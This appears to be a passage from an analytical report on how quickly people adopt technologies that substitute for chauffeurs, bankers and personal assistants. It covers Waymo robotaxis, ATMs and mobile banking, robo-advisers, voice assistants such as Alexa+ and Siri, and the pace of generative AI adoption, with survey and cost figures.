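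Varian expected middle-income people to own driverless cars, but they first got to use them through ride services, which spread the cost of an expensive car over many passengers. He also expected driverless cars to manage freeways before busy city streets, but Waymo carried passengers on city streets for years before offering them freeway trips in California in November 2025. It has suspended those trips twice since. Freeways are simpler to drive on, but mistakes there happen at high speed, and a car that meets a situation it can't handle cannot safely stop where it is.

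### One city at a time

Waymo has to prepare each new city before it can launch there. In Germany, it said it would begin by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It then needs permission, depots, chargers and cars. Software agents need none of this physical preparation, though they face gatekeepers too.

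In California, Waymo needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to drive its cars on public roads and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. In August 2026 the commission approved an expansion to 18 counties. The area covered by Waymo's filings then grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, but Waymo said it would open the new territory gradually. A permit therefore sets the earliest date a service can start, and the actual start can be much later.

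### Vehicle costs and fares

An investor summary, *Alphabet Guides $180B CapEx After 31% EPS Gain*, reports that Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, costs an estimated $75,000 and has 42% fewer sensors than the previous system. Half a million rides a week across 3,800 cars is about 19 rides per car per day. A car that lasted five years at that rate would provide about 34,000 rides, for a vehicle cost of about $2.20 per ride.

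The car therefore accounts for only a modest part of the fare. Waymo also has to pay for cleaning, charging, depots, engineers and remote staff. In California, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September, or about four times for every hundred rides. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in those three months on revenue of $372 million. Waymo is funding its growth with outside money, as Uber did in the 2010s. Hong also reports that Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

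Robotaxis have not undercut human drivers on price. Obi, an app that compares fares, found that in San Francisco in spring 2025 the average Waymo ride cost $20.43, against $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. By the end of that year the gap had narrowed, with averages of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. Passengers don't tip robotaxis, which narrows it further. People were still paying extra for a car with no driver, so some riders must have valued the privacy, the novelty or the driving itself.

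Waymo is also courting heavy users. Its invitation-only membership costs $29.99 a month and returns 10% of each fare as credit (Waymo, 2026), so on fares alone it pays off after about $300 of rides a month, or 15 rides at San Francisco prices. The announcement quotes a Phoenix commuter who never got a driving licence and takes a Waymo to the office every day. For that commuter, the robotaxi is much closer to a chauffeur than Uber was for most of its customers.

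### When one car has an accident

In April 1905 a chauffeur working for Hildebrand Harmsworth, a member of the British newspaper family, hit and killed a four-year-old boy in a Hertfordshire village and drove on. He denied it to his employer, who believed him and offered a £100 reward for information. A court eventually sentenced the chauffeur to six months' hard labour and cleared Harmsworth, as Horner recounts, but the case did not stop other chauffeurs in Britain from driving.

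Regulators treat a robotaxi company differently, because there is no driver to punish and every car runs much the same software, so a fault in one car is probably present in the rest. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her while trying to pull over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

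Waymo has had milder versions of the same problem. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones, it paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026, then brought them back gradually from late July. California rides fell during the pause, averaging about 13% below April's peak in July and August, and recovered in September. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after several cars had entered a closed construction area and another had tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. The department called the freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The practical effect is limited, since only five of its 13 areas had freeway service, according to Aguilar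 Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these episodes suggest. By the company's own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. This is better evidence about city streets than about freeways, which passengers have used only since late 2025. The distance is also too short to tell whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths, because human drivers in the United States would be expected to have only three or four fatal crashes over that many miles.

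Waymo's good average did not prevent the ban, because the DMV was concerned about one kind of mistake that kept happening after the company said it had fixed it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, believes passengers are equally demanding. In *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), he says people expect robots to be better than humans, and that a driverless car has "gotta be magnitudes safer". Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about what the cars cannot do, including how often remote staff step in.

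### Fear before and after a first ride

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked Americans about self-driving cars for a decade. In 2016, three-quarters said they would be afraid to ride in one. The figure fell to 63% by late 2017, then rose back to 73% a few months later, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. It was 68% in 2023 and 61% in 2025. Fear fell only slowly as the technology improved over the years, and one company's accident seems to have made people more afraid of self-driving cars in general.

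J.D. Power, a consumer research firm, found in 2025 that about three-quarters of people who had ridden in a robotaxi trusted the technology, compared with about a fifth of those who had not. The gap overstates the effect of a first ride, because people who are afraid of robotaxis rarely order one.

San Francisco gives a cleaner comparison, since the polls there include people who have never taken a ride. GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for robotaxis among the city's voters rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. Over the same two years, fear of driverless cars in AAA's national survey fell by only seven points. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people get used to driverless cars mainly by living among them. If so, the time needed for permits and mapping delays public trust as well as service.

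## How fast did software replace bankers and financial advisers?

Software that handles money needs no depots, chargers or city permits, so a company can offer it across a whole country on the day it launches. Its history therefore shows more clearly than the robotaxi's how quickly people adopt a cheap substitute once it exists. "Banker" covers two jobs. A *teller* takes deposits and pays out cash at a bank's counter. A private banker or financial adviser decides, or helps a client decide, how to invest savings. Cash machines and banking apps are self-service substitutes for the teller. The *robo-adviser*, software that chooses and manages a customer's investments for a small fee, is a delegated substitute for the adviser. Far fewer people use robo-advisers than cash machines or banking apps.

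### Cash machines and tellers

Chemical Bank installed a cash machine in New York in 1969, according to the University of Michigan Ford School. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife, an economics blog.

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gave the best-known explanation. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to win customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The two changes nearly cancel out, leaving 18.6 tellers for every 20 at the start (13 × 1.43). The remaining tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling other services. Deregulation may explain some of the new branches too, because it let banks expand across state lines in the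 1980s and 1990s.

Writers on AI still use the story. Schickling (2026), the chief economist of the fund manager Vanguard, opened a *Fortune* article on AI and jobs with it. The story describes the period up to about 2007 well, but the number of tellers has fallen since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 607,960 in May 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*) and 423,570 in May 2020. Its *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035. The counts differ slightly in coverage, but not by enough to explain a 44% fall in the eighteen years to 2025.

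Banks have reduced the number of tellers largely by hiring less. Advertised teller jobs have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, and only 4% of tellers move up to better-paid roles such as loan officer.

The fall therefore began almost forty years after the first cash machines, and phones probably caused much of it. Customers usually went to a branch to use a cash machine, but a phone made the trip unnecessary. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, links branch closures to online and mobile banking, especially at large banks, which are better at serving customers online. Brookings, a think tank, notes that a 2003 act of Congress helped make it possible to deposit a cheque by phone. The US had slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, so at first banks must mainly have put fewer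 tellers in each one.

### Banking by phone

Only the biggest American banks had mobile apps in 2010, but about 80% of banks had them by 2019, with small community banks the slowest to adopt them, according to research by the finance scholar Haendler described in SMU's *How Mobile Tech Infrastructure Has Forever Changed Competition in Banking* (2025).

Customers took up mobile banking quickly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) surveys American households every two years. Among households with a bank account, the share that had used mobile banking in the past year rose from 23.2% in 2013 to 40.4% in 2017 (RegReport, *Rates of ‘unbanked, underbanked’ households fell in 2017, report states*, 2018) and 74.9% in 2023 (Christensen, Presler and colleagues, *2023 FDIC National Survey of Unbanked and Underbanked Households*, 2024).

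| Main way of using the account | 2013 | 2017 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 33% | 25% | 21% | 15% |
| Computer or tablet | 33% | 37% | 23% | 20% |
| Mobile phone | 5.5% | 15% | 34% | 48% |

The mobile row exaggerates how fast people learned to do their own banking, because many of the new phone users must have been banking on a computer already. The share of households banking by mobile phone or computer rose from about 39% in 2013 to 68% in 2023, much more slowly than the share using phones alone.

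The same survey allows a rough test of the Varian Rule. In 2019, 38.1% of households with incomes of at least $75,000 banked mainly by phone, and in 2023, 35.1% of households with incomes below $15,000 did. The poorest households were a little over four years behind a group that includes much of the middle class. Varian's 2013 timetable allows five years for that lag, and his 2011 timetable allows ten. But the gap may be widening, because the poorest group gained only about one percentage point between 2021 and 2023, while the better-off group gained six. Age made a bigger difference than income. In 2023, 77% of households headed by someone under 25 banked mainly by phone, against 19% of those headed by someone 65 or over.

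Tellers have also kept more customers than the table suggests. In 2023, 67.9% of households with an account used a teller at least once, and 3.6% used only tellers.

Mobile banking required very little of its users. It cost nothing extra, customers' money stayed at the same bank, and they could see at once whether a payment had gone through.

### Robo-advisers and their fees

A traditional adviser commonly charges about 1% of a client's investments each year. Betterment and Wealthfront, two American robo-advisers founded in 2008, charge about 0.25%. On $100,000, the traditional adviser's fee is $1,000 a year and the robo-adviser's is $250.

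The minimum account fell even further than the fee. Goldman Sachs usually expects its private wealth clients to have about $10 million, but its robo-adviser, Marcus Invest, opened in 2021 with a $1,000 minimum. Betterment accepts almost any amount. In price and availability, robo-advisers are a clear example of the Varian Rule.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) describes how robo-advisers work. Most build on a method economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The software estimates each investment's average return and how strongly the investments rise and fall together, then finds the mix with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. It usually buys exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares or bonds that trade like a single share. It can also time sales of losing holdings to reduce the customer's tax bill.

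S&P Global estimated that robo-advisers managed about $99 billion in 2016 and forecast $450 billion by 2021. One robo-adviser, Betterment, grew from about $12 billion at the end of 2017 to more than $55 billion in early 2025, but American share prices roughly doubled in those years, which would have raised its assets even without new customers. Customer numbers are a better measure of adoption. Betterment's rose from 306,000 to more than 900,000, partly because it bought accounts from competitors. Even if every customer were a separate household, that would be about 0.7% of American households.

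Surveys find somewhat wider use. In spring 2024, the Financial Health Network, a non-profit research group, asked American households where they had looked for financial information over the past year. 3% named a robo-adviser or automated investing app, while 42% named their bank. Some people may leave their money with a robo-adviser without thinking of it as a source of information, so the share of users could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to look like mass adoption.

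### Firms that closed their robo-advisers

JPMorgan decided in December 2023 to shut its robo-adviser. In April 2024, Goldman Sachs agreed to transfer customers of its own robo-adviser, Marcus Invest, to Betterment, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman strikes deal to exit robo business* (2024). In early 2025 Ellevest, an investment firm aimed at women, transferred its automated accounts to Betterment and kept only clients with at least $500,000 to invest, according to InvestmentNews' *Ellevest exits robo-advice business, transfers assets to Betterment*.

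Low revenue per customer helps to explain these exits. Betterment's average customer in 2017 had about $39,000, which brings in $98 a year at a 0.25% fee. That has to cover advertising, customer service and software. The business can work for a specialist with few staff, such as Betterment, which had no more than 200 employees in 2017, or one for every 1,500 customers. It is much less attractive to a bank that earns $10,000 a year from one client with $1 million. *Wrong Product, Wrong Client*, a post by the consultancy Datos Insights, attributes the closures to the kind of client that robo-advisers attract rather than to the technology.

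Hybrid services, which combine software with a human adviser, did better. One of them, Personal Capital, had only 11,300 customers in 2017, but they had about $354,000 each, nine times Betterment's average. Vanguard opened a hybrid in 2015 that charged 0.3% a year and required $50,000. By 2018 it managed roughly $100 billion, several times what Betterment and Wealthfront had together at the end of 2017. Many of its customers already kept their savings at Vanguard, so they did not have to trust an unfamiliar company. Access to a human adviser also added little to the price. On $100,000, Vanguard's hybrid cost $300 a year, $50 more than a pure robo-adviser.

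### Why a lower fee attracted few people

Saving $750 a year seems like enough to make people switch, and the savings compound over time. If $100,000 earns 5% a year before fees, it grows in twenty years to about $219,000 with a 1% fee and about $253,000 with a 0.25% fee, a difference of about $34,000.

But many investors don't know what they pay, and a lower price cannot attract those who think they pay nothing. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, surveyed 2,861 Americans with investments outside their retirement accounts. One in five thought they paid no fees, and another 18% did not know how much they paid. Of those who owned mutual funds or exchange-traded funds, 41% said they paid no fund expenses, although nearly all such funds charge them. Advisers usually take their fee straight from the account, so the client never has to write a cheque.

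The saving is also smallest for the people robo-advisers were meant to reach. In the same survey, 41% of investors had less than $50,000 outside their retirement accounts. On $25,000 the lower fee saves about $188 a year, assuming a human adviser would have taken the account. Most would not, so the alternative for small savers was picking funds themselves or doing nothing. Only 34% of American adults have any investments outside retirement accounts. Inside retirement accounts, many workers already have a target-date fund, which moves their money gradually from shares to bonds as they approach retirement, often for less than a robo-adviser charges. Some of the demand for cheap automatic investing therefore went to target-date funds, which robo-adviser adoption figures leave out.

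People also seem to want more from an adviser than a portfolio. Bessen argued in 2015 that computers could pick shares but that advisers provided reassurance when markets fell. Lin and colleagues found that 69% of investors used recommendations from a professional who advised them personally, up from 66% in 2021. Investors under 35 were nearly as likely as older ones to do so, at 67%, so demand for personal advice may not change much with a new generation. The number of personal financial advisers in the United States grew from roughly 200,000 in 2008 to more than 300,000 in 2023, while robo-advisers were available.

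D'Acunto and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by the investment firm BlackRock in which people's main reasons for choosing a robo-adviser included convenience, simplicity and not having anyone push unwanted products on them. Price may still have mattered, because low fees may have made the service possible even if customers chose it for other reasons.

### A free robo-adviser in India

D'Acunto and colleagues also studied a case where price was no obstacle. In July 2015, an Indian brokerage gave its clients a free tool, the Portfolio Optimizer. It loaded a client's shares, calculated the mix with the best expected return for its risk, and listed the trades needed to reach that mix. The client could approve all the trades with one click. The tool was closer to an assistant that asks permission than to Betterment, which trades without asking each time.

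The people who took it up had more money with the brokerage and were much more active than those who did not, so they were not the ones who most needed help. Users logged in an average of 658 times during the study, against 433 for non-users, and made 186 trades, against 122. The two groups were of similar age, and 71% of each were men.

The median user ran the tool only once. About 1,200 of the roughly 2,000 weekly requests came from first-time users, and requests peaked when the brokerage advertised.

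The tool helped clients who had held only one or two shares. They roughly doubled the number they held, their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved. Clients who already held more than ten shares traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns did not improve on average.

The researchers also looked at how investors react to losses. Many people sell shares that have risen and hold on to shares that have fallen, hoping to get their money back. Economists call this the *disposition effect*, and measure it as a gap:

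gap = share of winning holdings sold − share of losing holdings sold

An investor who sells two of ten winners and one of ten losers has sold 20% of the winners and 10% of the losers, a gap of 10 percentage points. Among users of the Indian tool, the average gap was about 2 points, and it fell by about 0.6 points, or roughly 30%, after they first used it. Part of that drop may be mechanical, since the software recommended selling losers and the clients only had to click.

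A simple before-and-after comparison could also mislead, because someone who tries the tool after deciding to manage money better might have improved without it. The study therefore used the brokerage's phone records from days when its human advisers called clients to promote the tool. It compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who missed a call from the advisers on the same day. The fall in the disposition effect held up in this test, but the overall fall in volatility did not. The comparison is still imperfect because everyone in the first group had agreed to try the tool, while some of those who missed the call would have refused.

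### Agents that manage money

Banks have been cautious about adopting autonomous AI agents. BCG's *From Branches to Bots* (2025), a consultancy's report on retail banking, found that most banks were still running AI pilots and that only early movers had deployed some autonomous agents. It attributes this to old computer systems, unease about who answers for an AI's decisions, and customers' reluctance to let AI into private financial matters. BCG sells advice on adopting AI and urges banks to move quickly, so its report of limited results is fairly credible.

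Meta and OpenAI both offered general-purpose personal agents to the public in 2026, but there is no reliable count yet of people who let an agent manage their savings. The closest figure is for chatbots, which 3% of households had used for financial information in the Financial Health Network's 2024 survey. The same share had used robo-advisers. Chatbots reached that level about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, while robo-advisers had been available for more than a decade. However, asking a chatbot about a pension is a much easier decision than giving an agent control of the account.

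The clearest early gains in BCG's report come from AI agents that work for banks. One Asian bank cut the cost of collecting overdue debts by 30% to 40% by having agents contact borrowers and negotiate with them. Some customers may therefore have to deal with a bank's agent before they have one of their own.

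## Did digital assistants replace personal assistants?

Of the three jobs Varian named, personal assistant is the one companies most directly want AI agents to do. Office software had been changing that work for decades before he wrote, by helping managers type their own letters and keep their own diaries. Then Apple, Google and Amazon brought out voice assistants. Hundreds of millions of people soon had one, but they mostly asked it for music and the weather.

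### Managers became their own secretaries

Until the 1980s, a manager who wanted to send a letter usually dictated it to a secretary, who retyped the page if the manager changed a sentence. Word processors made corrections easy, email replaced many letters and phone messages, and shared calendars let colleagues find a free hour without calling a secretary. Like the cash machine, these tools were self-service substitutes. Each made only part of a secretary's job quicker, but by enough that managers took that part over, as the careers guide Vault notes.

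The table gives official US figures for full-time secretaries and administrative assistants from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service.

| Year | Secretaries and administrative assistants |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.33 million |
| 2005 | 2.68 million |
| 2010 | 2.40 million |
| 2014 | 2.34 million |

The number of secretarial and administrative-assistant jobs fell by 28% in the ten years to 2010, before Apple launched Siri. The 2008 recession explains only part of this, since a fifth of the jobs had gone by 2007. Over the next four years, with voice assistants on the market, the number fell by just 2%. Basic Income Today's *More than 1.6 million secretarial and administrative-assistant jobs have vanished since 2000*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, compares the loss of these jobs with the decline in manufacturing. The loss of office jobs drew far less attention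 because offices lost secretaries a few at a time, while factories closed all at once.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects little or no change in the total number of secretaries and administrative assistants between 2024 and 2034. According to the Daily Herald, the bureau's projected 4% increase in medical secretaries offsets a continuing decline in most offices.

This history does not fit the Varian Rule. Many middle managers once had a secretary, or a share of one, and senior executives still do. As the tools improved, having a secretary became more of a luxury, and people without one used software to do the work themselves.

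### Almost everyone gets an assistant

Apple added Siri to the iPhone in 2011. Google Now followed on Android phones in 2012, and Google began replacing it with Google Assistant in 2016. Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014 with the Echo, a *smart speaker* (an internet-connected loudspeaker that answers spoken requests).

Judged only by who had an assistant, Varian's 2013 forecast did well against its deadlines of 2018 and 2023. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), an annual survey of Americans aged 12 and over, put smartphone ownership at 83% in 2018 and 91% in 2023, and by then nearly every new smartphone came with an assistant. Apple reported in January 2018 that people were actively using Siri on more than half a billion devices, up from 375 million seven months earlier (MacRumors, *Siri is Now Actively Used on More Than Half a Billion Devices*, 2018).

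Smart speakers are a cleaner measure of adoption, because people had to choose to get one. Edison Research has tracked them since 2017.

| Year | Americans aged 12 and over with a smart speaker |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% |
| 2018 | 18% |
| 2019 | 23% |
| 2020 | 27% |
| 2021 | 33% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2023 | 36% |
| 2024 | 34% |
| 2025 | 35% |
| 2026 | 39% |

Smart speaker ownership grew fivefold in five years and then stalled. The rise in 2026 may be smaller than it looks, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) reports that 35% of adults had one a month later. In Britain, 22% of households had a smart speaker in 2020 and 39% did in early 2022, according to the communications regulator Ofcom (2022).

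### What people asked their assistants to do

Many people who had a digital assistant did not use it. Deloitte found that in mid-2018, 88% of British people aged 16 to 75 had a smartphone, but only 34% had ever used its voice assistant and 9% used it daily. Malik (2024) compared Apple's figure of 1.5 billion Siri requests a day with an estimated 2.2 billion Apple devices in use. That is about two requests per device every three days, and Malik suspected that the total included accidental requests.

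The people who did use digital assistants used them for only a few tasks. The next table compares a 2018 survey described in *Fortune* (Morris, 2018) with 2025 results from YouGov. The surveys asked different groups and worded the tasks differently, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Task | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing music | 70% | 51% |
| Checking the weather | 64% | 59% |
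| Looking up answers | 53% | 47% |
| Making calls | 36% | 39% |
| Controlling lights and other home devices | 31% | 19% |
| Ordering food (2018) or shopping (2025) | 17% | 14% |

YouGov also found that 40% set timers or alarms and that 9% used an assistant to start an action in another company's service. Few of these tasks resemble a secretary's work. Calendar management does, but only a quarter of Britons who use an assistant every day use it to manage their calendar, according to YouGov's *30% of Brits use digital assistants daily*. Smart speakers have been a better substitute for radios than for secretaries, and Ofcom reported that 13% of British radio listening went through them.

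More frequent use did not lead people to hand over bigger tasks. A British survey reported in Netimperative (2019) found that the share of people using a voice assistant every day rose from four in ten to seven in ten within a year. Only one in ten had used a smart speaker to help with shopping, and 8% had ordered a takeaway with one.

### The $40 billion forecast

A 2018 forecast by the consultancy OC&C shows what can go wrong when forecasters treat ownership as a measure of use. According to *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* (2018), OC&C estimated that Americans spent $1.8 billion by voice in 2017, when 13% of households had a smart speaker. It predicted that 55% would have one by 2022 and that voice shopping would reach $40 billion.

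About 16 million households (13 per cent of roughly 126 million) had a speaker in 2017, so spending that year works out at roughly $110 per household. At the same rate, the 72 million households that OC&C expected to own one in 2022 would have spent about $8 billion. To reach the forecast $40 billion, each household would have had to spend five times as much as in 2017. Most of the forecast growth therefore depended on households spending more through their speakers, for which there was little evidence.

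The ownership forecast was too high, but the spending forecast was much further off. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports that half of American households with internet access now have a smart speaker, with or without a screen. In August 2018, the news site The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those buyers had not tried again, which leaves about two repeat buyers per thousand owners. Amazon disputed the numbers without giving its own, according to Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018).

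Amazon sold Echo speakers at or below cost because it expected to earn the money back when people used them. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That business also includes Kindles and Ring doorbells, but both were profitable. A former senior employee told the newspaper, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer."

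Amazon's way of measuring success helped hide the problem. Managers credited each device with an estimate of what its buyers later spent elsewhere at Amazon, and two teams could take credit for the same Prime subscription. In 2024 the company still pointed to hundreds of millions of devices in use. It said that more than half of Echo owners had used one to shop, but would not say how often they did so or how much they bought.

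### Ability, access or demand?

The early assistants were not very capable. In YouGov's survey, 27% of users complained that the assistant did not understand their requests, the most common problem. Malik used Siri mainly to start calls and send texts from a watch, and it sometimes rang the wrong person. In 2018, the Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News* found that most people used smart speakers for basic requests and that many were frustrated when they tried something complex.

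A second possible explanation is that the assistants lacked access to the accounts they needed. This was true for many errands, but not for shopping on Amazon. Amazon made Alexa and already had customers' addresses, cards and order histories, yet people did not buy much by voice. By 2019 outside developers had also launched more than 100,000 add-ons for Alexa, so it had some access to other companies' services. Access was probably necessary for a good assistant, but it did little for one that could only follow simple commands.

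Demand is harder to judge. In YouGov's survey, 42% of people who did not use an assistant said they saw no need for one, while 19% mentioned privacy. *Privacy is sooo… yesterday* quotes Varian's 2013 prediction that worries about privacy would soon seem "quaint". He was partly right, since more non-users cited a lack of need than privacy, but their lack of interest also contradicts his claim that everyone would want an assistant.

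Most people who saw no need for Siri had never employed a secretary. They were comparing it with tapping the screen themselves, which lets them order something in a few taps and see the price, picture and reviews. The self-service tools that replaced many secretaries had also made the remaining chores easier, so Siri had less to offer by taking over those chores. People might still want a better assistant for tasks that remain tedious, such as planning a trip or disputing a bill.

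Karpf argues that digital assistants did not replace personal assistants because other products were more profitable. Engineers were promising software agents in the early 1990s, but companies made more money from what he calls "digital sales associates", recommendation systems that keep people on a site and sell them things. Amazon's record only partly fits this explanation. The company hoped that Alexa would sell more goods, and since June 2026 customers have been able to buy from inside advertisements on Alexa+, the new version, according to Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026). But Amazon also spent billions for years with little return. It put more than $1 billion into Astro, a home robot intended as a butler, and three years after the launch it still sold the $1,600 machine only by invitation. A lack of investment therefore cannot be the main reason that Alexa remained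 little more than a smart timer.

### The relaunch on language models

In 2025 and 2026 Amazon and Apple rebuilt their assistants on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. This partly tests the three explanations, because the assistants became more capable while many people kept the same speakers, phones and accounts.

Amazon began offering Alexa+ to selected customers in early 2025. It had a million users by June (Çelebi, 2025, *Alexa+ now talks to over one million users*) and more than 10 million by early 2026. It is free for Prime members, and Amazon set the price for others at $20 a month. A Consumer Reports reviewer used it for months and found it much better than the old Alexa, though it still had odd glitches.

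According to Dataconomy, people have two to three times as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the original Alexa, and shop three times as often. These are Amazon's figures for early users, who were probably keener than the average owner. Shopping's share of Alexa use stayed about the same or rose by at most half, because conversations grew too. Amazon has not published how often people shopped before, and if purchases were rare, tripling them would still leave few.

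More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the year to autumn 2026, according to Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (2026). Alexa for Shopping is mainly the chat assistant in Amazon's app and website, called Rufus until May (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026). Customers can delegate small tasks to it, such as changing delivery instructions or pausing a repeat order. But it also answers questions about products, and the total can easily mislead as a measure of delegation because it includes anyone who asked one question during the year. American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order, but people planning a large purchase may be more likely to ask for advice.

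Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few customers did much shopping through outside agents, because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to the retailer. Jassy had a reason to play down these agents, since Amazon had just blocked Meta's Muse agent from its site, but his explanation also fits the history of voice shopping on Alexa.

The new assistants have not revived smart speaker sales. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that shipments will fall 6% this year, partly because phones now offer the same kind of help.

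The 2025 YouGov survey mostly measured use of the old assistants, so it cannot settle whether AI upgrades have changed people's habits. Alexa+ had only just passed a million users that summer, and Apple had not yet upgraded Siri. Gizmodo nonetheless took the survey as evidence that people barely use assistants differently after an AI upgrade.

Apple released a test version of Siri AI in September 2026. In November, its chief executive, John Ternus, told analysts that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, but he gave no figure for the new version (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%*). Apple had announced the same total on 9 September, days before the release (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026, *Apple*), so the growth since 2024 came from the old Siri. Ternus also called the new version "primarily request-based today", meaning that it mostly acts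 when asked. Google Now was already sending people reminders they had not asked for in 2012.

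## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies, and does that hold for agents?

Smart speakers took about twelve years to reach 39% of Americans. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code on request, passed that level within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By most measures chatbots, its most common form, have spread faster than any major technology before them. How fast agents are spreading is much less clear. Published figures run from under 1% of one company's users to 68% of American adults, because the people publishing them count different things.

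### Chatbots, PCs and the internet at the same age

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. Their questions, described in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, closely follow the wording of older government questions about PCs and the internet so that the answers can be compared. The economists count each technology's age from its first mass-market version: IBM's PC of August 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT.

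The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a summary by the same economists, reports that 39.4% of people used generative AI in the first survey. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the PC 20% after three. The internet took about five years to reach AI's level, and the PC about twelve. Most of AI's lead came from use at home. At work, 28% of employees used generative AI, compared with 25% for PCs at a similar stage, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*.

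By May 2026, 62% of working-age adults used generative AI and 45% of workers used it for their jobs, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). PC use was at 66% twenty years after IBM launched its PC, and generative AI has come close to that in three and a half years.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* also gives 62% for May 2026, but this is probably not an independent estimate, because the Stanford monitor lists the three economists' survey among its sources.

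Much of the growth came early. The economists' current series, FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, puts use at 44.6% in August 2024, higher than the figure they first published. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put it at 54.6% in August 2025. Use therefore grew by about 25 percentage points a year in ChatGPT's first 21 months and by about 10 points a year since. At the early pace, use would have reached nearly 90% by May 2026.

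The survey's participants come from an online panel, which could favour people who are comfortable with technology. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) guard against this by questioning about 5,000 people each quarter and weighting the answers to match official data on age, income and employment. Their ChatGPT figure also agrees with one from a survey that picked home addresses at random and included people without internet access.

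### How adoption times have shortened

Many people expect AI to spread quickly mainly because adoption times have shortened over the long run. The research institute Epoch AI tried to estimate how quickly in *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), which starts from a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig showing the share of American households with electricity, telephones, microwaves and other technologies up to 2005. For each technology, Epoch AI measured the years it took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households. It then plotted those times against the date of introduction, fitted a line for each threshold, and extended the lines to 2022.

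Technologies introduced around 1900 took about 40 years to reach 70% of households, and those introduced around 2000 took about 17. The table compares the extended lines with actual adoption after ChatGPT's release. The actual times for 10% and 30% come from Epoch AI's estimates of weekly ChatGPT use. Those for 50% and 70% come from the economists' survey and cover any use of generative AI by people aged 18 to 64.

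| Share reached | Time expected from the trend | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 years | just under 2 years |
| 30% | 10.5 years | about 2.5 years |
| 50% | 12 years | under 3 years |
| 70% | 13 years | not reached after 3.5 years (62%) |

Epoch AI could not observe American ChatGPT users directly, so it multiplied ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers by the American share of visits to its website, about 16%. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to close a six-year gap.

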